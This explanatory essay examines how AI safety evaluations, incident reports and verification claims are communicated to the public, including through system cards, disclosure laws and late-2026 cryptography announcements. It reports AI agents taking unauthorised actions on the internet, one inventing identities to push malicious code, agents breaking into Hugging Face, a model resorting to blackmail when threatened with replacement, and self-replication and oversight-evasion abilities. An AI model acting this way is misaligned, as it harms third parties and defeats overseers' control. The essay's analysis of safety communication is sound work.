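# How AI safety findings and progress on verification are communicated to the public

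## What is communicated, by whom and to whom

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a system's developers or users intended. Some governments and a few outside research groups run their own tests. People use these tests, called safety evaluations, to judge the risk a system poses. Most people with a stake in the results will never read them in their original form. They will hear about them in a news story or a minister's speech, after several other people have shortened and reworded them.

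Public reporting of this kind is fairly new. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began work in November 2023 and has tested more than 30 leading models. For two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It then decided the public needed them too, as it explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Test results, incident reports and verification claims

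A test result shows what a system did under conditions the tester chose. In late 2023, for example, the models AISI tested completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 9% of the time; two years later the figure was 50%. Developers publish results like these in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Many also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold.

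An incident report describes an unplanned event in which an AI system did, or nearly did, something harmful or unauthorised, in testing or in use. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents, which are models that use software tools and work through many steps on their own. In 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. One agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

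The third kind of message says that an outside party has confirmed a claim, or could confirm that someone is keeping a commitment. Early in 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on the risks its systems pose. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, reviewed the section on AI that automates research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This does not imply that the conclusion is false. METR objected, among other things, that a survey on how people used the model was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

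"Verification" covers two different jobs. One is checking a developer's claims about its own products and practices, as in METR's review. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to do this regularly, with access to confidential material, because companies in many industries have a poor record of "grading their own homework". The value of such a check depends on how far the auditor has to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out any deception large enough to matter, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A reader who sees only the words "independently verified" cannot tell how much the auditor relied on the company.

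The other job is to check that states or companies are keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a government may refuse to limit its own AI work if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. These checks have to work against a determined cheat, possibly a state with billions of dollars to spend on hiding a violation. Both papers discuss agreements that governments might make in future, so they tell the public that compliance could be checked, with some doubt remaining even after all the agreed checks. A good audit of one company's claims is very little evidence that compliance with such an agreement could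 be checked.

### Who speaks, and what it costs them

Developers know the most about their systems, and according to UN India's *AI explained* they carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. They also have the most to lose from bad news. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI later published a 37-page account, which revealed that it did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Such an admission can drive customers away and invite regulation. But alarming news can work as advertising, because it makes the product look powerful. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents that summer. Developers can therefore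 expect some disbelief whether their news is good or bad.

A government institute has no product to sell, which helps its credibility, but it depends on the companies' cooperation and its government has a reputation to protect. AISI could switch off the models' filters against misuse only because the developers treat it as a trusted partner. The July incident was also awkward for AISI because it was reporting on its own supervision as well as on the models. In its account, AISI is frank about the lapses but also calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". It declined to give interviews for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so journalists had to work from the written text.

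Independent evaluators rely on their distance from AI companies for credibility, but they are never completely separate from them. Donors fund most of METR's work, and it accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. In the spring of 2026 it also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). An evaluator risks losing such access if it is harsh, but if it is lenient it risks losing the trust that makes its opinion valuable. Funding may also push evaluators towards finding problems, since donors who fear a loss of control over AI have less reason to fund a group that keeps finding nothing wrong.

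Companies can also set the terms of an outside investigation. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. The work behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) took three people a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR disclosed these limits and said that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted them. Evaluators can also have ties to each other. AISI has announced that it intends METR to carry out an independent review of AISI's own July incident, and METR lists AISI among its funders. This does not make the review worthless, but readers should know about it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED, recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship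 with the developer of the system they test, and the case for disclosure is as strong when the body under review is a public institute.

The strength of international panels is their breadth. The UN (2026) presented the first report of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in July 2026. The panel's 40 members come from every region of the world and serve in a personal capacity. Fudan University describes the panel's task as recording where scientists agree and differ, to inform policy discussion. Such a body gains authority by speaking for many experts, and would quickly lose it if governments came to see it as a campaigner. Breadth also makes it slower, and the UN panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027.

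### Who listens

People want different things from the same finding. Voters need a rough idea of how serious a danger is and whether anyone competent is dealing with it. Journalists need something new that they can explain in a few hundred words, and what they choose to cover determines much of what voters see. Legislators want to know what a law could change. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident and how to anticipate the next one.

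Users of AI want to know whether the product they are using is safe and what they should do about it. AISI addressed this directly in its report on the July incident. It said that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it had tested, and that the best protection for organisations was still ordinary security practice, including caution with code from outside. Technical reports do not usually give non-specialists advice they can act on.

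### From a test to a headline

A finding typically passes through five stages: the test, an internal report, a public document, a press summary and the reader's understanding. Information can be lost at each stage.

The test is already narrower than the question people care about. AISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and turned off the filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. These conditions differ from everyday use, and AISI could not tell how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere. Scores also depend on which questions are sampled. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on a new set of similar questions, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better.

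What testers report to their colleagues depends on what they notice. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs, so without the Tor traffic there might have been no report. Staff then searched the full set of runs, and they have since begun to audit older evaluations for similar behaviour they may have missed.

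People deliberately remove evidence when they turn an internal report into a public document, often for good reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality. Readers then lose the means to check the conclusion. METR observed that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public could not see. Forlini noted that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident left out the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents.

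The choice of which figure to put first also affects readers' impressions, even when all the figures are correct. AISI led with 10 runs out of 122, or 8%. Further down, it gave the runs for each model, from which readers can work out that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten, in 43 runs, or about one in five.

Press coverage tends to leave out the test conditions and how often the behaviour occurred. AISI had stated that no model escaped its secure test environment, but Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, wrote of agents "breaking out of safety tests". The phrase has some basis, because the agents did go beyond the task, but most readers will take it to mean that they defeated a barrier, when AISI itself had supplied the internet connection. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* gave the figure of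 10 runs in 122 in the text but not in the headline. It also reported that the agent took on a new identity after a reviewer challenged it, whereas AISI had written only that the agent considered this. Scientific American used the phrase "going rogue" in its headline, but its text was more careful. It told readers that the agents had not broken out, and quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's objection that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident.

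Some of the exaggeration may begin in press releases rather than with journalists. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading UK universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. It found that 81% of stories overstated a finding about cause and effect when the press release had done so, compared with 18% when the release had kept to the paper. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, and its percentages should not be applied to AI because it covered only health research. It does suggest that the institutions issuing releases have more control over how their findings are reported than they like to think. The study also found little evidence that exaggeration increased coverage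 and none that caveats reduced it, though few releases contained caveats. People sharing posts may be more put off by caveats than editors are. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) found that messages that expressed uncertainty spread less well.

Readers are the last to drop detail from a finding, usually by generalising it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2025) later wrote that many people took the result to apply to all tasks, when it applied to software tasks that a computer can score. The paper had discussed this limit at length, and METR wished that the blog post had been clearer about it. Quoting a sentence out of context also makes a finding seem more general. Fortune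 (2025) explained that an Anthropic model had turned to blackmail in a fictional scenario, but on its own, the article's sentence that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced" seems to describe the model's usual behaviour.

### Informing, warning, reassuring and persuading

Whether a message has failed depends on what its sender wanted. A sender who wants to inform tries to give readers an accurate picture, including what is uncertain, whatever they then decide. One who warns wants readers to notice a risk and take precautions. One who reassures wants them to feel calm or trusting, and one who persuades wants them to agree with a view or support a policy.

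The phrase "hacking spree" is a decent warning. People will remember it, and some may become more careful. But it informs them poorly, because it suggests that the behaviour was typical. Conversely, a reader who takes in all of AISI's caveats may conclude that nothing much happened and miss the institute's point that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new.

Publishing results can both inform and reassure the public only while the results are good. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists better public understanding, trust, and "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development" among the reasons for publishing AISI's results. If the next set of results exposed a serious lapse, people who understood it correctly would rightly trust the institute somewhat less. An office that measured its success by trust would have to count this as a failure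 of communication.

A subtler difficulty is that trying to persuade affects people's choice of words. In the experiments reported in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025), people passed on numerical estimates either as numbers or in ordinary language. A reward for persuading made senders 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to choose language, which they slanted more than they slanted numbers. The receivers were effectively persuaded but ended up with a less exact account. *Five rules for evidence communication*, a comment in *Nature*, advises scientists to inform rather than persuade.

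The advice is hard to follow exactly. The UN's announcement of its panel's report included an appeal from the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for leaders to act together and without delay. Such appeals are part of his job as a political officeholder, but this one reached the public in the same text as the science. Even a sender with no policy to promote has to decide which conclusion to put first. In 2025 METR found that experienced software developers worked more slowly when they were allowed to use AI tools. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing fast, and worried that people would read the result as proof that the tools were useless. They considered leading with a milder point, that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, which they also thought more likely to hold in other settings. But they put the slowdown in the title of the main chart because they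 had measured it, and because their own view of where AI was heading might be wrong.

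## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

An organisation has to decide which findings to release before it chooses which figure to lead with. It starts with what the law requires it to publish, then works out what outsiders would need to check its claim, and removes whatever would help an attacker or a competitor. These aims often conflict, because the details that let an expert repeat a test may also let a criminal repeat an attack. What gets published therefore depends a good deal on who makes the final decision and whether they benefit from keeping quiet.

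### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with a very large amount of computing power. Its main publication duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must post their safety frameworks on their websites and explain any significant change within 30 days. When they release a new model of this size, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the part that outside evaluators played. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a finding that a model often deceives its users could fall well below the threshold.

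SB 53 lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These descriptions help lay readers by telling them that something is missing. If readers know that a company removed its test results for security reasons, they can at least ask who else has seen them.

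New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets the same revenue threshold as California's law. It also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and gives them less time than California does to report serious incidents.

Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies disclose much more to the regulator than to the public. They sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send their safety framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. They are required to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

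All three sets of rules leave developers wide discretion over how much detail to publish, so their choices depend partly on what they and their evaluators consider good practice.

### What outsiders need and what attackers could use

In guidance published by ISED, Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, they should report the test's purpose and method, the exact version and settings of the model, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest.

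Several of these items can change what a result means, even though they sound like minor technical details. If a model refuses a dangerous request that a tester made only once, as an ordinary user might, readers learn little about how it would respond to an attacker who reworded the request hundreds of times. A reported refusal rate may also depend on a second AI model that graded the answers, so readers need to know whether a person checked a sample of its grades.

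The institute recommends "selective disclosure", which means withholding particular details for a stated reason while publishing the rest. It would hold back techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and test questions that contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. It would also keep a large share of ordinary test questions private, because developers may otherwise train later models on them, which would make a high score mean very little. Evaluators can replace the sensitive material with a description of how they wrote and checked the questions, or with harmless invented examples.

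How much to withhold also depends on the audience. A developer may need every detail of a flaw to fix it, and the institute would let governments and other trusted bodies see sensitive material under controls. The public would get enough to understand and assess the result, but not the parts that would help an attacker.

This advice is sensible, but it covers the easier half of the problem. Its reasons for secrecy all concern misuse or test validity, and it offers little guidance on trade secrets, which SB 53 expressly allows developers to protect. It also assumes that evaluators are free to decide what to publish, when in practice the developer or a government may make the final decision.

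### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Within a week, the public learned of two sets of AI discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. The two sets were unrelated, but many people took them for one story. Anthropic published one set in full on 30 November 2026. The other came from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two companies and the US government kept almost everything about it secret.

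Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for any existing computer to solve in a useful time. A large quantum computer, if someone builds one, could solve the problems behind RSA and other common methods. Governments are therefore moving to "post-quantum" standards, which are based on different problems. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

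On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased Claude model. One paper described a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It beats earlier methods only on versions of those problems far larger than any in use. At the sizes in use, it is much slower than known attacks, which are themselves impractical. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but somewhat lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in a less efficient alternative.

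An outside panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, agreed in its own published assessment that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard, though it expected others to improve the method. It also advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum standards, since a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would not be enough.

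The panel was not entirely independent. Anthropic had shown the findings to several members in advance, and IBM developed the algorithms behind both standards. This matters less because the papers are public, so a cryptographer who thinks the panel was too relaxed can point to the error.

Most of the alarm came before publication, when people knew something was coming but not what. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) traces part of it to Sunday 29 November, when an Anthropic security engineer posted a link to the panel's new website. People online guessed that AI had broken the encryption everyone uses, and the engineer had to explain that the post was not an announcement. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like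 him to reassure owners of cryptocurrency.

Kobeissi has a point, because Anthropic could have said that no system in use was at risk without revealing anything about the method. This might not have ended the rumours, since the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already written on the Friday that the coming result would not endanger deployed systems, and the speculation continued. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the papers.

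Lay readers could reasonably conclude from the lattice papers that the encryption on their phones was no weaker in practice than it had been the week before, and that AI can now surprise specialists in this field. They could not check the mathematics themselves, but they could see that experts had everything they needed to do so.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reported that the three bodies did not name the affected systems. They had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA sent a sterner warning to the operators of the most sensitive government systems. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quoted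 the NSA calling the discoveries, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat".

These messages are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. But denying an "immediate and widespread" threat could mean that no one was in immediate danger or that only a few targets were, and readers could not tell which.

British officials gave the public a little more information. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, but gave no specifics. He said that 70% of UK internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that people should not worry about their bank accounts. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, the prime minister's spokeswoman added that the public should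 keep their devices up to date, which was probably the most useful advice non-specialists received that week.

Journalists had to guess at what was withheld. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported that US technology firms had warned that the encryption underpinning the internet was "no longer safe", but the firms' joint statement had called for a faster move to new standards. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the security company Cloudflare, had encouraged the stronger reading by posting that he had been briefed on something big and could not yet give all the details. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* cited Anthropic's lattice research as an example of the advances behind the NSA's warning. This was a natural guess, because the lattice papers described the only discoveries that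 had been made public.

Because the facts were secret, investors were guessing too. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove ownership, fell by as much as 15% on 3 December, to its lowest level in more than two years, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade*. The timing suggests that the warnings played a large part, but there were other pressures on the price, since Bitcoin had already lost about a quarter of its value in November, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto crisis deepens as Bitcoin fails to offer refuge*. In the same article, even Kobeissi, a specialist, could only reason from the government's behaviour, arguing that officials would have handled the announcement differently if they had seen an immediate danger to cryptocurrencies.

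OpenAI and Anthropic did not issue a joint statement until 5 December, two days after the fall. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or indicate what an attack would cost, and said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

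There is a strong case for this secrecy, because publishing a method would help attackers before defenders had replaced the vulnerable systems, and even naming an algorithm would help them know where to look. But it also prevents outsiders from testing the claim that there is no immediate threat. The companies also had an interest in defending their research. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the NSA had asked them to suspend their cryptography research, and the companies argued in the statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

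Perhaps the most informative part was the companies' timetable for their own systems. They had planned to move them to post-quantum standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The expense suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. The NCSC, however, kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work, and the US standards agency promised a faster timetable without giving dates. Readers cannot tell whether these bodies disagree about the danger or have different systems to protect.

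So a lay reader could conclude that some older cryptography has a real flaw and that the remedy is already available, but could not conclude that any particular service was unsafe or work out how long it would stay safe. "No immediate threat" is less reassuring for some people than for others. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, which matters little for next week's bank transfer but a lot for medical records that should stay private for decades.

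Anthropic had been much more open in July 2026 about an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future US standard, publishing the full technical details and code that demonstrates the attack. Its choices in the three cases are fairly consistent. It published everything when the target was only a candidate or the attack was far from practical, and withheld the method when the weakness affected systems in use. That rule is defensible, but it leaves the public least informed about the weaknesses it has most reason to worry about. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that two members of the US Congress asked for a classified briefing on AI and encryption, which would at least let elected representatives question the companies on the public's behalf.

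### Evidence that only the reviewer sees

Most people accept that a security flaw should stay secret until someone has fixed it. Secrecy is harder to justify when the withheld material is commercially valuable and directly relevant to a public risk, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. It had access to staff, internal data and results from unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's warning that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

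Under the terms of the work, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on redacted material, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed in a table which key evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

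It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Redacting ambiguous evidence does more harm than redacting clear evidence, which one competent reader could report almost as well as a hundred. Other experts might well interpret the ambiguous evidence differently, but they cannot see it.

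Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, McCandlish said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The safety argument is plausible, but the company had a commercial reason to make the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how many were made for safety.

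Even so, the public learned things it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR (2026) had used a similar method to review Anthropic's February report, reading the unredacted text and describing the redactions. A reviewer who can read the redacted material and is free to object gives readers some protection against a misleading public version. A second reviewer with the same access would give them more, especially where the evidence is open to interpretation.

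### Who may speak to outside evaluators

Reviewers also depend on employees speaking to them candidly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about whether candor with reviewers was the reason.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he was told, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired for repeatedly warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to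 suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three dismissed researchers had sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, saying Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

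OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to working with them.

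OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, and it generally keeps employment matters private, so the public cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they understood to be their job, or OpenAI may have applied an unclear rule to people whose warnings it did not welcome. Either way, colleagues who deal with evaluators now have reason to be more guarded unless they know exactly what they are allowed to share.

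California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks when they report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not extend this protection to reports made to private evaluators such as METR, so what staff may tell an evaluator depends largely on company policy and the company's agreement with the evaluator. If both sides put those terms in writing before an investigation begins and give them to the staff involved, employees can answer an evaluator's questions without having to guess whether they could be dismissed for it.

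## Writing reports that non-specialists can read

Engineers, regulators, journalists and ordinary users often receive the same document, and a passage exact enough for an engineer is usually too dense for everyone else. Writers can simplify the sentences or put a shorter version before the full one. Either approach can give lay readers a sentence that is clear but not quite true.

### Inside a system card

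In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations. The card is 244 pages long and would take about eight hours to read at two minutes a page. Much of it covers tests for the most serious kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer systems, and a long section covers misalignment. Other chapters discuss the model's possible welfare and its performance at ordinary work such as coding. A summary at the front gives the main conclusions.

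A patient lay reader can learn a fair amount from such a document. The summary gives the release decision and the company's reason for it, which in this case was the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The chapter headings show which dangers the company tested for and, by omission, which it did not. Readers need little training to follow the accounts of specific incidents in which a model misbehaved.

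The scores are much harder to use. A 60% success rate means little to a reader who doesn't know what a skilled person would score, or whether the test resembles anything a criminal would try. The card may explain both, but if the explanation comes forty pages after the score, the reader will probably not connect them.

Even a patient reader cannot learn what a report leaves out. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, by Brooks, Huang and Mace, gives an example involving model cards, an older and shorter kind of document that Google researchers proposed in 2018. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in a public collection of 400 million captioned images assembled by LAION, a nonprofit. A year later, the card for a popular model trained on LAION's data did not mention this. It contained only a warning about "strongly discomforting and disturbing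 content". It also omitted that LAION's new filter, when checked on a sample of 3,000 items, had correctly labelled only four of the twelve harmful ones. Lay readers could have understood the warning without learning how serious the problem was.

### The man who wrote OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson, who led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety reports, was neither a programmer nor a data scientist. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* described his team as a go-between, close enough to the engineers to follow their work and able to explain it to everybody else. He oversaw the reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the company's current safety framework. In October 2026, after three and a half years there, he resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken.

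The criticisms quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* are about OpenAI's pace and overconfidence, and do not accuse it of falsifying the reports. Robinson objected in particular to "iterative deployment", which The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* explained as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He thought this had worked for chatbots but was too risky for AI agents that act in the world. In a passage of his essay quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

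Robinson's point about aircraft and reactors is easy to understand, and a voter might reasonably find it more informative than a page of test scores. But a system card has no obvious place for it, because the card describes a model rather than the company that built it. Someone could understand every test in a card and still not know whether the people in charge had ever run anything dangerous. Developers could partly fix this by adding a page on who reviewed the results and who had the power to stop the release.

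Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, thought one of Robinson's own reports, the system card for OpenAI's Astra model, did contain the bad news. He described it as "screaming that things are horribly wrong, for those with ears to hear". Mowshowitz has been alarmed about AI for years, so he may be reading too much into it. But if he is right, the card failed to inform most of its readers, because only someone who has read many system cards can tell what is unusual in one.

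OpenAI seems to recognise that explaining safety work is a job in itself. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* described a listing, since removed, for someone to explain the company's technical safety work to outsiders. The person hired would decide which details matter and help readers understand both the safeguards and "the uncertainties that remain". The listing also asked for someone who could find "the narrative thread". These duties will sometimes conflict, because some important details won't fit the story.

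### The same results at several lengths

Few people will read a 244-page report, so many organisations publish a short version with the main findings and a longer one with the evidence. The short version can leave out detail, but it should not lead readers to believe anything that the longer one contradicts.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is a good example because its findings are available at several levels of detail, which are easy to compare. The report covers models released up to October 2025. It opens with an executive summary, and the full text has charts and notes on method. The institute also published the five key findings as a separate web post, and the government added a factsheet.

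The summary is organised around five findings. AI abilities are improving rapidly in every area the institute tested. Safeguards are also improving, but the institute found weaknesses in every system it examined. Some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control are improving. There are early signs of wider effects on society. For example, over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social contact. Finally, the gap between models that anyone can download and the best closed models has narrowed to between four and eight months. Most readers could read only the summary and get a fair picture of the state of AI in late 2025.

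The numbers are easier to misread. Near its top, the summary says that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months, which a lay reader could easily take to mean that models get twice as many answers right. A few lines later, it explains that the doubling refers to the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete unaided. Readers have to reach the body of the report to learn that this length is a time horizon, the measure METR uses, so models fail at tasks of this length half the time. They also learn there that eight months is an upper bound, so the real doubling time may be shorter.

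The result for scientific knowledge is even easier to misread. According to the summary, models now beat the institute's expert baseline on open-ended questions by "up to 60%". The body of the report shows that the experts, mostly people with doctorates, answered 38% of the biology questions correctly. Since 60% more than 38% is about 61%, the best model answered about six in ten correctly, compared with about four in ten for the experts. Giving the two scores makes the result much easier to picture, and it is still impressive. Some readers will take the original phrase to mean a gap of 60 percentage points, and others will take it for the model's own score, which happens to be close to 60%.

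Some limits appear only in the full text. For example, models struggled to design plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. The warning not to treat the report as a forecast also appears only there, after the summary, so many readers won't reach it. The trend in success rates on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks starts at 9% in late 2023 in the web post, but at just over 10% in early 2024 in the summary. Both can be correct, but a journalist who sees both will have to work out why they differ.

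The summary handles its most frightening number better. The success rate on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In the same paragraph, the institute adds that it has no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously, so anyone who quotes the whole paragraph includes the caveat.

People in a hurry are most likely to read the factsheet, but it contains none of the five findings. In it, the UK government explains what the report is, why it is publishing the report, how it will use it and what it is doing about the risks. Readers learn that officials test AI systems and intend to keep doing so. That may be what a press office needs, but it doesn't tell readers how capable the systems are.

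Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* synthesizes the evidence on general-purpose AI. It is part of a series commissioned by countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in England. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The full text comes with summaries for policymakers who need the conclusions but have no time to go through the evidence.

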